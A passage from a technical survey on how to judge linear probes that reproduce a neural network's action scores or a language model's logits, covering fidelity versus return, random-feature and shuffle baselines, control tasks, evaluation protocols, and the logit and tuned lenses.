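Here A is the average advantage of the copy's actions over the network's, which is normally negative, and D is the largest total difference between their action probabilities in any single state. The last term accounts for not knowing which states the copy will visit, and it is very large. If the network and the copy always take their top actions and disagree in even one state, D is 2. With γ = 0.99, the last term is almost two million, while no return can exceed 100. Dispoto and colleagues used the bound in designing a training method, but the bound is too loose to certify a probe.

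### Why small errors compound

A probe's mistake changes the next state. If the network would have avoided that state, the data used to fit the probe probably contained nothing like it. The probe is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the states in that data.

Suppose the probe errs once in 1,000 steps and never recovers from its first error. It then loses about 5 steps of good play in a 100-step episode and about 19 in a 200-step episode, so doubling the length almost quadruples the loss. If the probe recovered at once from every error, it would lose 0.1 and 0.2 steps. In all these cases, the probe would agree with the network on 99.9% of the network's states.

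The effect of small copying errors depends on the task. Dispoto and colleagues trained linear policies to copy deep Q-networks on two standard control problems. In Inverted Pendulum, where the agent keeps a pole balanced on a cart, they note that small errors quickly compound and lead to failure. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car rocks back and forth to get out of a valley, small errors had a limited impact and plain imitation was enough. The pendulum task also shows that agreement can be too strict a measure. It had 100 numbered actions, with forces that followed a sine wave through two full cycles, so different actions could apply practically the same force. A copy that chose a different action with the same force would lower the agreement without changing the play.

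The standard remedy is to collect data from the copy's own play, as DAgger does. The copy plays, the expert labels each state with the action it would have taken, and the copy trains again on all the data so far. In behaviour cloning, the copy learns the expert's actions only on states the expert visited. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compared methods, including these two, by training about 40,000 simple copies of expert networks. Behaviour cloning did worse than DAgger on both classic control problems and simulated robots, probably because its copies weren't trained on the states they reached in their own play.

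A researcher can refit the probe on states from its own play, since the frozen network can score any state the probe reaches. Even without refitting, it is useful to measure fidelity separately on states from the network's play and states from the probe's. The separate measurements are unnecessary if the network's head is exactly linear and the probe has recovered it.

### Fidelity in simplified copies of policies

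Most of the evidence on how these measures relate comes from simplified copies of trained policies. These copies usually learn the network's chosen action instead of its scores, and many take the game state as input instead of a hidden layer, so the results only partly apply to probes.

In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) copied deep Q-networks with decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, and with kernel machines, which compare each new state with stored examples. In Mountain Car, they measured action agreement on a grid of 100 positions by 100 speeds. They also ran the copy and the network from 400 starting states and computed the typical difference between their returns, as a fraction of the largest return.

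Agreement was the better guide to performance. As the ordinary decision trees grew deeper, their agreement with the network rose steadily, and trees with at least seven levels matched or slightly beat the network. The difference in returns barely changed with depth, rising slightly. In a car-racing game played from images, kernel machines with up to roughly 60% agreement were essentially unusable as drivers, while those with perfect agreement on the held-out frames drove as well as the network.

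The relationship was less clear in CartPole, another pole-balancing task. Dahlin and colleagues suggest that their grid included many states a good player seldom reaches. Comparing two functions on an evenly spaced grid is a fair test of whether they are alike, but it can be a poor guide to how they will perform.

Agreement was a much worse guide to performance in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and Tan, 2023). In one task from the strategy game StarCraft II, where the agent commands eight marines, five kinds of copy agreed with the network between 76.5% and 79.1% of the time, but their win rates ranged from 0.7% to 78.8%. The copy with the highest agreement won 24% of its games. The best player, a support vector machine (a type of kernel machine), agreed 76.9% of the time, 0.4 points more than the worst player. When copies have such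 similar agreement, their performance depends on which decisions they get wrong, which the overall agreement rate doesn't measure.

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) compared three kinds of copy in three games. They recorded 1,000 episodes of each trained agent and fitted the copies to the agent's actions. For the Atari games MsPacman and RoadRunner, the copies took as input 16 features that a convolutional network extracted from the screen. For LunarLander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, the inputs were eight physical quantities such as speed and angle. The agents were trained with DQN, which learns Q-values, or with PPO or A2C, which learn policies. The table shows each copy's return as a percentage of the original agent's.

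| Game and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

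The A2C agents in the two Atari games took the same action in every state, so any copy matched them and the results are uninformative.

The poor results for linear regression are not evidence against linear probes, because this copy didn't produce a score for each action. It predicted the action's number and rounded to the nearest whole number, as if action 7 were meaningfully between actions 6 and 8. Qian and colleagues call this ill-posed. Their logistic regression is much closer to a linear probe, since it computes one weighted sum per action and picks the highest. It kept at least 74% of the return in every case except A2C on LunarLander.

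With the DQN agent on LunarLander, the tree agreed with the network in 78% of states and logistic regression in 73%. But the tree earned less than half the network's return, while logistic regression earned almost twice the network's return. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one. That makes sense for someone who wants to use the copy to play the game. But a high return shouldn't count in the copy's favour if the goal is to learn what the network does, because a copy that earns almost twice the network's return is behaving differently from the network.

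### Replacing a language model's output head

A language model also scores options in its last step. Its output head multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix with one row per token (a word or part of a word), giving each token a score called a logit. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) rebuilt these matrices for eight models, replaced each original head with the rebuilt one, and compared the two on the same held-out states.

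The rebuilt head is not a probe, because He and colleagues made each row from a limited number of shared directions (at most 256 in the main experiments) and worked mainly from the head's weights instead of fitting a map from activations to scores. But the test shows how the measures behave when a linear head is slightly wrong and there are many options (131,072 for Ministral-3-8B).

The rebuilt rows explained 88.8% of the variance in the original rows for both Ministral and a distilled version of Llama. But the Ministral head kept the same top token in 90% of states, with a median KL divergence of 0.09 bits, while the Llama head kept it in only 75%, with a divergence of 0.43 bits. In the small model Gemma-4-E2B, a larger set of directions raised the explained variance from 71% to 83%, but top-token agreement fell from 62% to 33% and the divergence rose from 1.9 to 6.4 bits.

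This explained variance is measured on the head's weights, not its scores, so it isn't the R² of a probe. The results are a reason not to judge a copied head by how close its weights are to the original's. The effect of an error in a row of the weights depends on whether the hidden states vary in the direction of the error, so equal errors in the weights can have very different effects on the logits.

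He and colleagues also checked how agreement varied with the top token's lead. On 10,000 passages of ordinary web text for each of the Qwen models, the rebuilt heads ranked the original head's top token first 82% to 84% of the time. This rose to 97% to 100% when that token had led by at least 2 logits in the original head, so most of the disagreements were between close competitors. In a separate test on five models, the rebuilt scores put the original top token ahead of the fifth-ranked token in 94% of cases, but ahead of the runner-up in only 82%.

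### Fidelity is not accuracy

All the measures so far except return compare the probe with the network, and they leave open how accurate either of them is.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studies the difference between fidelity and accuracy with a linearity score. For a network f and the linear function g that best imitates it, the score is

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)),

which is the R² between the network and its imitator. The networks predict a single number and have no actions to choose from. The imitator reads the network's inputs x, not a hidden layer, so λ measures how nearly linear the whole network is.

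The first dataset is artificial, with y = x sin(x) plus noise. The network predicted y with an R² of 0.98, but the linear imitator had a λ of −0.01, so it didn't match the network at all. A linear probe on the last hidden layer would still have matched the network perfectly, so a low λ doesn't limit how well a probe on a later layer can match it.

The second dataset contains medical insurance costs. The imitator matched the network closely, with a λ of 0.92, but its R² for the actual costs was only 0.67, compared with the network's 0.87. A linear model trained directly on the costs, without the network, did better than the imitator, with an R² of 0.78.

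Eshbaugh's explanation is that the network's advantage lay in the nonlinear part of its predictions, which the imitator left out. That would explain why the imitator lost the network's advantage over the direct linear model, but not why it did worse than that model. If OLS fits both linear models to the same data, the difference between their predictions is the best linear prediction of the network's errors. The imitator copies these linearly predictable errors, so it does worse the larger they are. Its shortfall against the direct model here, 0.11 of the variance in costs, is most of the network's total error of 0.13. This suggests that a simple linear correction could have removed a large bias in the network, at least if the figures come from comparable data. The paper refers to several cases in which imitators did worse than direct linear models, but its figures show this only for the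 insurance data.

In the third experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house prices on the middle 80% of the income range, then tested it there and on both extremes. The imitator's fidelity, λ, was about 0.65 in both the middle range and the top 10%, but its accuracy relative to the network changed. In the middle range, its typical error was 0.199 higher than the network's 0.519. In the top 10%, its error was 0.086 lower than the network's 0.927. In the bottom 10%, λ fell to 0.29 and the imitator was again less accurate than the network.

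## How much of the match would appear without any learned structure

An R² of 0.8 against a network's action scores can be weak evidence of learned structure. A probe with enough weights reaches 0.8 even on random numbers, at least on the states used to fit it, and a linear map can predict many things well from an untrained network's features. To attribute a match to training, a researcher has to know what R² the same procedure gives when training has contributed nothing.

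### Fitting pure noise

Suppose a researcher replaces the network's scores with random numbers and fits a probe with d features to n states. OLS projects the list of n targets perpendicularly onto the subspace of predictions that the probe can make. After subtracting averages, the targets lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions, and the probe's predictions fill d of them. Random targets point in no particular direction, so on average each dimension holds an equal share of their squared length. The projection therefore keeps a share of

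expected R² = d/(n − 1),

which is about d/n. With 512 features and 1,024 states, the probe explains half the variance of pure noise. With 10,240 states it explains 5%, and with 513 it explains everything.

Real scores are partly predictable, and fitting the noise in the remainder raises the R² further. If a linear map from d features accounts for a share s of the variance and the rest behaves like noise, the R² on the n fitted states is about s + (1 − s)d/n. With 512 features and 1,024 states, a true R² of 0.6 would appear as about 0.8.

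On new states, a probe fitted to noise does worse than always predicting the mean, because its weights add random variation to the predictions. For normally distributed features, the expected squared error on new states is about n/(n − d) times the variance of the targets. Here that factor is 2, so the probe with an R² of 0.5 on the fitted states has an R² of about −1 on new states. This is the main reason to report only held-out results.

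### When held-out states are not really new

Held-out testing removes the chance level only if the test states are independent of the fitted ones. For example, a dataset might contain 100 episodes of 100 frames each, from a game that picks a new background for every episode, with one random number per episode as the target for all its frames. If the researcher splits the frames at random, every episode will have frames in both the fitting and test sets. A probe with 512 features can then learn which number goes with each background, so its held-out R² can be close to 1 even though the targets are noise. Splitting by episode brings it down to zero or below. The same error can affect action scores, because they usually change little from one frame to the next.

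Even a split by episode leaves the same tasks in both the training and test sets, which can hide a probe's failure on new tasks. The robot-policy study *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* tested a probe on one policy's visual features using the RobotWin benchmark. The probe had an R² of 0.87 on new demonstrations of familiar tasks and −0.85 on unfamiliar tasks.

The probe is fitted without access to the average of the test targets, so a constant shift in its predictions can be enough to make R² negative. If its predictions match the test scores except that each is too high by two standard deviations of those scores, R² is 1 − 4 = −3.

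*Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* fitted probes for an object's position in a robot's familiar scenes, then tested them in scenes altered by changes such as new lighting, camera angles and object layouts. The median R² was −1.32 on one set of features and −3.33 on another. Probes refitted on the altered scenes recovered some of the lost accuracy, so much of the position information was still linearly readable, but with different weights. A researcher who finds a negative R² for action scores should check the centred R² and action agreement before concluding that the match has failed.

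### Why random features can be enough

A rectified unit with random weights computes a ramp. Along any line through its inputs, the output is zero up to some point and a straight slope after it, or the reverse. Suppose the target depends only on a ball's height. A weighted sum of ramps that start at ten different heights can follow any curve made of straight pieces that join at those heights. With a hundred ramps, it can follow most smooth curves closely. The ramps need no training, because OLS finds the weights on them.

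Kutluozen and colleagues state this as a proposition. Suppose the features are random and independent, with no feature's output ever larger than c, and there are m targets. One can write each target as a weighted average over all the random features that could have occurred, and v measures how large the weights in that average have to be. The mean squared error can then be at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of features is at least

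d = mc²v²/(εδ).

The proof treats the actual features as a random sample from all possible features. The squared error between the sample average and the full average shrinks in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of features. With one target and c and v both equal to 1, a thousand features give a squared error of at most 0.01 with 90% probability.

The proposition guarantees that good weights exist, but not that OLS will find them from a limited number of states. It also requires a target that varies smoothly, since v becomes very large for a jagged one. Action scores can be jagged. When the ball in Catcher is about to land, moving the paddle's starting point by a single step can turn a certain catch into a certain miss. Matching the scores may therefore take far more random features than recovering the ball's position.

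A linear map can predict object positions in a simple game fairly well from the outputs of an untrained network. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, passed Pong screens through six convolutional encoders with random weights and fitted linear maps from their 3,136 outputs to the positions of the ball and both paddles. On screens not used for fitting, R² was between 0.832 and 0.985.

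Even so, none of the agents that Norton trained on top of the same encoders reached a training score of 18, out of a possible 21, in 50 million steps. When Norton subtracted the game's average screen from every screen, agents with the same encoders reached 18 within 5 million steps, although the R² for the positions, between 0.935 and 0.985, was not very different from before. The probes show that a linear map can recover the positions accurately from features that are very hard for an agent to learn from. Norton added them after the main experiments, and they don't test the cause of the slow learning.

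### Three tests beyond the probe's fit

Kutluozen and colleagues found in a simulation that an ordinary probe couldn't distinguish trained networks from untrained ones once the networks were about 100 units wide, so they propose three further tests.

Reverse prediction fits a linear map from the targets to the activations and computes the share of the activations' total variance that the map explains. Suppose 2 of 20 units carry the two targets and the other 18 carry unrelated variation of the same size. An ordinary probe predicts the targets perfectly, but the reverse R² is only 2/20, or 0.1. In the simulation with 1,024 units, the ordinary R² was 1.000 for every network. The reverse R² was 0.99 for networks trained with a strong penalty on large weights, 0.78 for networks trained without it, and about 0.2 for untrained networks.

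To test spectral concentration with two targets, the researcher takes the two directions in which the activations vary most, rescales the activations along them to equal variance, and computes how much of that variance the targets predict. In the transfer test, the researcher fits the probe under one condition and tests it under another.

On artificial scenes of people and animals, all three tests distinguished a trained version of the image network DINOv3 from an untrained one. The targets were 12 positions in each scene.

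| Test | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, R² | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse prediction, R² | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Transfer to another drawing style, correlation | 0.46 | 0.10 |

The transfer row gives a correlation because the raw R² for the trained network was −58.8. The network's activations had a different scale in the second drawing style. Rescaling the probe's output on half of the new images raised R² to 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other.

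Each test can also give misleading scores. An untrained ResNet-50 transferred between the drawing styles better than a trained one (correlations of 0.46 and 0.27). On 3D Shapes, a set of pictures of single objects, the reverse R² was 0.67 for the untrained DINOv3, 0.11 for the trained one and 0.84 for raw pixels. The targets account for most of the variation in such plain pictures, so a network can score highly by changing its input very little. The comparison on 3D Shapes also reversed when the researchers coded hues as plain numbers instead of points on a circle. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore treat high scores as necessary but not sufficient for a representation organised mainly around the targets. The reverse and spectral tests are also linear, so a network that encodes a target faithfully along a curve gets a low score.

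Reverse prediction is less useful when the targets are action scores. In Catcher, the last hidden layer completely determines the network's scores, even if the scores account for only a tenth of the layer's variation. A low reverse R² would show that most of that variation is not linearly related to the scores, but not that the network fails to use the rest. The transfer test applies more directly to action scores, because the frozen network also provides them under the new conditions.

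### A random baseline for robot policies

*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* includes a random baseline for a target that resembles an action score. The target is 0.99 raised to the number of steps remaining in a successful attempt, and zero throughout a failed one. The data contain 311,719 frames from 1,400 attempts at tasks such as opening a drawer. The table gives the R² of ridge probes on different features.

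| Features | New demonstrations | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, a robot policy | 0.755 | 0.549 |
| Pi0.5, a robot policy | 0.738 | 0.551 |
| DINOv2, a general image network | 0.690 | 0.510 |
| Random projection | 0.557 | 0.392 |
| Pi0, a robot policy | 0.304 | 0.070 |
| The robot's own joint and gripper readings | 0.201 | 0.111 |
| Share of the attempt completed | 0.033 | 0.030 |

OpenVLA's features look extremely informative compared with elapsed time, but less so compared with the random projection, which reaches about three quarters of their R² on new demonstrations and trails by 0.2. DINOv2 has most of that lead too, so learning to control a robot seems to have added only about 0.05 to 0.07 to R². Pi0 scores well below the random projection, which shows that training can also make a target harder for a linear probe to read.

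The paper treats the random result as strengthening its case because the trained features score clearly higher. That is fair for most of the features, but the comparison slightly favours the trained networks, since each of their rows gives the best result from several layers.

A second control tests whether the probe predicts success through shortcuts, such as recognising an easy task or estimating how far the attempt has progressed. The researchers paired frames from the same task and timestep whose targets differed by at least 0.20, and counted how often the probe gave the higher score to the frame with the higher target. Over ten runs with 4,605 pairs each, probes on Pi0.5 ranked the frames correctly 92% of the time on average. Neither the task nor the timestep can explain this, because both are the same within a pair.

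The paper compares the 92% with a shuffled control of about 50%. That control randomly swaps which frame of a pair counts as the higher one, so it would give about 50% for any probe, including one that worked entirely through shortcuts. A random projection tested on the same pairs would be a more informative comparison, and the matched-pair results don't include one. The 92% rules out two specific shortcuts, but how much of it depends on training is unknown. (The researchers also used the probe to select the robot's actions, which is a separate kind of evidence.)

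Matched pairs would also suit Catcher, where the size of a Q-value depends heavily on how soon the ball will land. Comparing only screens with the ball at the same height would show whether a probe matches anything in the scores besides the time remaining.

### Control tasks and the argument over complex probes

Language researchers met a related problem earlier. A probe that labels words as nouns or verbs may have just memorized a label for each word. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that maps "walk" to "verb" without using the word's role in the sentence.

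*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a control for linguistic probes. The researcher assigns each distinct word a random label, relabels the whole text, and trains the same kind of probe on the result. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so the probe can only memorise them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If a probe gets 95% on the real task and 90% on the control, its high accuracy is weak evidence that the network represents grammar.

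Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were about as accurate as multilayer probes on part-of-speech tagging, and more selective. Multilayer probes were more accurate on the harder task of predicting which words depend on each other. Changing the design of multilayer probes could make them more selective with a small loss of accuracy, but dropout, the most popular way of constraining them, often didn't make them more selective.

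Other papers object to the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in a control task. The best model for the control task is then a pure memoriser, so the task is a poor imitation of language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a prompt-based probe got 74% on a control task, only 20 points less than on the real one, although other tests in the paper suggested that the probe itself learned little. The paper questions the assumption that random labels measure only the probe. A representation that identifies each word clearly makes random word labels easier to learn, so a high control score may partly reflect the representation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit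 the labels using the representation, and reports that this measure doesn't require the careful tuning that selectivity does.

These disputes stem from a disagreement about how powerful a probe should be. Some researchers favor simple probes because a complex one can work out an answer that the network never computed. Others favor complex probes, arguing that they give a better estimate of how much information the representation contains.

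The activations at every layer determine the action scores, and the native head computes the scores from them. A probe with the same design as the native head could match the scores perfectly by copying it, so a perfect match from an unrestricted probe would be uninformative. A linear probe on an earlier layer can fail, so its success is worth reporting.

### Controls when the target is the network's own score

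None of the studies above used a network's own action scores as the target, so their controls need some adapting. Four of them are useful here, and each tests a different explanation for a close match.

The simplest check is to fit the network's scores from its raw inputs, which is close to what Eshbaugh's linearity score measures. If a probe on the raw inputs fits the scores as well as a probe on the chosen layer, the layers in between haven't made the scores any easier to read linearly. This can happen even with complicated inputs. In the scenes of people and animals used by Kutluozen and colleagues, a probe on 3,072 raw pixel values had an R² of 0.995 for the positions, compared with 0.91 for a probe on the trained DINOv3. A poor fit from the raw inputs rules them out as the explanation for the match, but a layer of random rectified units might still fit the scores well.

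To measure how much of the match appears without learned structure, the researcher gives the same architecture fresh random weights, runs it on the same states, and fits a linear probe from its activations to the trained network's scores. The untrained network's own scores would be an uninformative target because its last layer would match them perfectly. Results can vary a lot between architectures. For the positions above, the untrained ResNet-50 had an R² of 0.95 and the trained one 0.93, whereas training made a clear difference for DINOv3.

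If a trained layer matches the network's action scores better than an untrained layer does, the difference isn't necessarily due to training, because a layer has an advantage in matching scores that were computed from it. For example, an untrained network's last hidden layer matches that network's own scores perfectly, while the last hidden layer of another untrained network generally matches them less well, although neither network has learned anything. One way to avoid this problem is to train a second network from a different random start and fit its layer to the first network's scores. The second network's layer doesn't have this advantage, so its lead over an untrained layer is better evidence of what training contributes.

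Shuffling the scores between states checks the procedure. Each state receives another state's full list of scores, which preserves the relations between actions. The result should be near d/n on the fitted states and zero or below on held-out states. A clearly positive held-out result points to an error in the code. But a plain shuffle can't detect leakage between neighbouring frames, because it gives neighbours unrelated scores. Exchanging the scores of whole episodes preserves the gradual changes from frame to frame. If a probe matches those exchanged scores well under a random split of frames but not under a split by episode, the random split is leaking.

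A shuffle can also be restricted to rule out one known shortcut at a time. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a language model's chain of reasoning will work when researchers transplant it. States early in the chain succeed more often, so position alone helps predict success. In one control, all the states at a position get the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. In another, the researchers shuffle the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat this second control. Their chance of ranking a random success above a random failure was higher by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another. For Catcher, the equivalent would be to shuffle the scores among screens with the ball at the same height. The probe's lead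 over that control would show how much of the match goes beyond the ball's height.

The last control keeps the trained layer and replaces the native head with a random one of the same design. The researcher then fits a new probe to the random head's scores. If the match is as close as it was for the real scores, the original fit mostly reflects how easily a linear map can approximate any head of this kind on these states. It isn't evidence that training produced a particularly simple relation between the layer and the scores. If the head is linear, the match in this control is always perfect.

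A linear probe can also match much of the output of a random head with rectifiers. If a rectified unit's input follows a normal distribution centred on zero, a straight line explains about 73% of the variance of its output. The figure is about the same, on average, for a random head with a single hidden layer of such units. An R² of 0.7 for a probe on the layer before such a head would therefore be unremarkable.

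A linear probe can match a random head much more closely when the activations lie far from zero relative to their spread. Norton explains that each random unit is then usually on for every input or off for every input. A head made only of such units is exactly linear on those states. In Pong, the outputs of Norton's random encoders typically lay about 27 times as far from zero as their spread, so a probe should match a random head almost perfectly there. For a fair comparison, the random head's weights should be about as large as the trained head's. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer is one way to achieve this.

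### How the protocol changes the result

A control is only useful if the researcher fits it in the same way as the probe. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, describes a case where the fitting procedure created an apparent difference between two versions of a network. Singh was reproducing LeWorldModel, which learns to predict events in a simple environment of two connected rooms, and used probes to read the agent's position from the network's 192 activations. The R² logged during training was 0.992 to 0.997 for one version and 0.931 to 0.953 for the other. With 4,000 new frames and the same procedure for both versions, the figures were 0.9977 and 0.9971.

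A gap of about five points shrank to 0.06 points in the later comparison. Singh attributes the change to the probes used during training having far fewer samples, so that the ridge penalty dominated the fit. But the later comparison also used versions of both networks in which Singh had repaired a normalisation fault, so the probe's protocol may not account for the whole change.

The penalty can distort a comparison with an untrained network even more. When Kutluozen and colleagues used the same fixed ridge penalty for both probes, the probe on DINOv3 had an R² of 0.88 and the probe on its untrained version had 0.33. When they instead chose each probe's penalty by cross-validation, which tests several values on held-out parts of the fitting data, the R² values were 0.91 and 0.66. More than half of the apparent benefit of training had therefore come from the fixed penalty. It shrank the untrained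 network's predictions much more because that network's activations had 14 to 29 times less total variance.

OLS has the advantage here of being unaffected by the scale of the features, but it does poorly with many features and few states, as the result of −1 for noise shows. In either case, the probe and its controls need the same states, the same split and the same number of samples, and a report of R² should include all three.

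### Fitting only on the states an agent visits

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, measured how much an agent's uneven sample of states affects a probe's result. The experiment used 153 small automata, machines that move between a few states in response to symbols. An agent chose the symbol on about half the steps, and the environment chose at random on the others. The agent saw the symbols but never the automaton's state, and received a reward if the automaton ended in certain states.

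After training, Allchin fitted linear probes to predict the automaton's current state from the agent's activations. To allow for states that occur very often, the measure was

recovery = (accuracy − majority share) / (1 − majority share),

where the majority share is the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. An agent that kept its automaton in one state 80% of the time would give even a useless probe an accuracy of 80%, but a recovery of zero.

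On data from the agents' own play, average recovery was below one half for 106 automata. Allchin then probed the same frozen networks on states from random play, and the number rose to 112. Ten automata fell below one half, while four that had been below it no longer were. In Allchin's words, the ten results had been "flattered by narrowed visitation". The agents' own play had covered at least 93% of the states, but a state can appear in the data so rarely that errors on it hardly affect the result.

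Ordinary least squares fitted to action scores has the same weakness, because it minimises total error over the recorded states, and common states dominate that total. A narrow sample can also raise the controls' scores, since random features have fewer situations to tell apart and a rectified head is more likely to behave linearly. A baseline measured on the agent's own play therefore can't be used to judge a probe tested on random play. The researcher can fit the probe and its controls on a mixture of both kinds of play and report the results for each kind separately.

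## What it shows when scores can be read from an earlier layer

A linear probe on an earlier layer uses a single weighted sum in place of all the later nonlinear steps. If it matches the scores closely, those steps have a nearly linear effect on the scores in the tested states. A close match does not show that the network has already chosen its action by that layer, or that the remaining layers do very little.

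### What the probe has to replace

Suppose the three numbers in the Catcher network's narrow layer are the paddle's column p, the ball's column b and the ball's height. Suppose also that, on the tested screens, the later layers turn them into scores of 0.05(b − p) for right and −0.05(b − p) for left. A linear probe on the three numbers matches these scores perfectly, even though that layer doesn't compare the ball with the paddle. The later layers subtract p from b, and the probe does the same subtraction separately.

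The same point has a general form in networks with residual connections, where each layer adds its output to the activations it receives instead of replacing them. If hₖ stands for the activations after layer k and Fₖ for the next layer's computation, then

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + Fₖ(hₖ).

Leaving out constants and normalisation, a final linear step with weights W gives the scores

y = Whₖ + W(Fₖ + Fₖ₊₁ + …).

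A linear probe on hₖ can reproduce the first term exactly, so its error is the part of the later layers' contribution that no linear map from hₖ can predict. An R² of 0.95 means that this part accounts for 5% of the variance in the scores, but the whole contribution could be any size. For example, if the later layers added −2Whₖ, every score would change sign. OLS would still fit perfectly, with weights of −W, but applying the final step at layer k would rank the actions in the opposite order.

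A match is informative only because the same linear map has to work for all the tested states. For a single state, a matching linear map is easy to find. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that holding the nonlinear terms fixed turns a modern language model into an equivalent linear system for a given input, but that system generally changes with the input.

### The logit lens

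In 2020 a writer who goes by the name nostalgebraist introduced a way to read a language model's intermediate layers without fitting anything. The logit lens skips the remaining layers and applies the model's output step directly:

LogitLens(hₖ) = U · LayerNorm(hₖ),

where U, the unembedding matrix, is the model's output head. As Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, explain, this amounts to setting every later layer's update to zero. It gives the scores the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing.

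A linear probe tests whether any linear map can recover the scores from a layer. The logit lens is a much stricter test, because the layer must already hold the scores in the form that the output step takes as input. It can't be applied to some networks. Catcher's output layer, for example, takes 20 numbers, so it can't be used on the layer that has only three.

In GPT-2, the lens's predictions approach the final output fairly steadily from layer to layer. The lens does much worse on other models. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers the lens's top token was often the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average predictions differed from the model's by a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the average predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model in the same family about 75 times larger, differ by only 0.0068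 bits.

When a layer gives a bad reading, it may lack the information or hold it in a different form, since the directions in which activations vary drift from layer to layer. A clear reading also needs careful interpretation. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such tools for non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

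### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues dealt with the drift by fitting a translation for each layer, made up of a matrix Aₖ and a constant vector bₖ:

TunedLensₖ(hₖ) = LogitLens(Aₖhₖ + bₖ).

They chose Aₖ and bₖ to minimise the average, over a large sample of text, of

KL(model's final probabilities ‖ lens's probabilities).

The tuned lens closely resembles a probe fitted to a network's own action scores, because both are trained to match the frozen network's output. Belrose and colleagues preferred this target to the correct next token because training a probe on correct answers rewards it for learning things the model hasn't learned. Using the network's output keeps outside knowledge out of the target, but the lens can still do computation that the later layers would otherwise do, as the probe did with the subtraction in Catcher.

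The KL objective weighs errors differently from OLS. If the lens's logit for token a is off by a small amount eₐ, and the model gives that token the probability pₐ, then

KL ≈ ½ Σₐ pₐ(eₐ − ē)², with ē = Σₐ pₐeₐ.

An error on one token therefore adds about 250 times as much to the KL objective when the token's probability is 0.5 as when it is 0.001. OLS counts the two errors equally. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, OLS on the logits would mostly fit tokens that the model would almost never output. With four plausible actions, the two objectives would differ much less. The KL objective has no closed-form solution, so Belrose and colleagues fitted the lens by gradient descent. Because layer normalisation comes after the translation, the tuned lens is not quite a linear probe on the logits.

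The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens in every model family tested, and its average predictions were much closer to the model's. The layer at which an answer first appears also depends partly on the method used to look for it. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a model arrives at "worst" as the opposite of "best". The logit lens shows the relevant processing only in layers 9 to 11, while the tuned lens shows it six layers earlier in the same model.

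A lens that reads the output more accurately isn't always better for choosing where to change it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compares the logit lens and the tuned lens as ways to choose a layer for steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to push the output in a chosen direction. On the model Gemma-2-2B, the layer chosen with the logit lens was the best or nearly the best in four of five task families, compared with only one for the tuned lens. For analogies, the layer chosen with the tuned lens was layer 21, where steering had 8% of the effect it had at layer 24.

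### Whether a lens relies on what the model relies on

Belrose and colleagues also tested the tuned lens with interventions. They first searched for the direction in the activations that most influenced the lens's output. They measured a direction's influence by setting the activations' component along it to its average value and seeing how much the output changed. They then looked for the most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Finally, they erased the same directions inside the model and ran the remaining layers as usual.

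At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, these directions' influence on the lens correlated with their influence on the model (Spearman's ρ = 0.89). No direction had a large effect on the lens but a negligible effect on the model.

In another test, on Pythia 160M, the researchers replaced the activations' components along the lens's ten most influential directions with values from a different, randomly chosen text. They then compared the resulting changes in the lens's output and the model's output. These changes were more alike at later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

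This is much better evidence than a close fit alone, but it doesn't show that the lens is intervention-faithful. A rank correlation of 0.89 would stay the same if every effect on the model were ten times as large and the effects on the lens were unchanged. Alignment is weakest at early layers, where the lens has to replace the most computation. The result also may not hold for OLS probes, since Emneby and colleagues found OLS probes that fitted better than ridge probes but had almost no effect when used for interventions.

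*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes one way a fitted lens can go wrong. A transformer's attention layers move information between token positions, so a lens at the last position may pick up a direction that merely predicts what attention will bring there later. Changing that direction would change the lens's output but not the model's.

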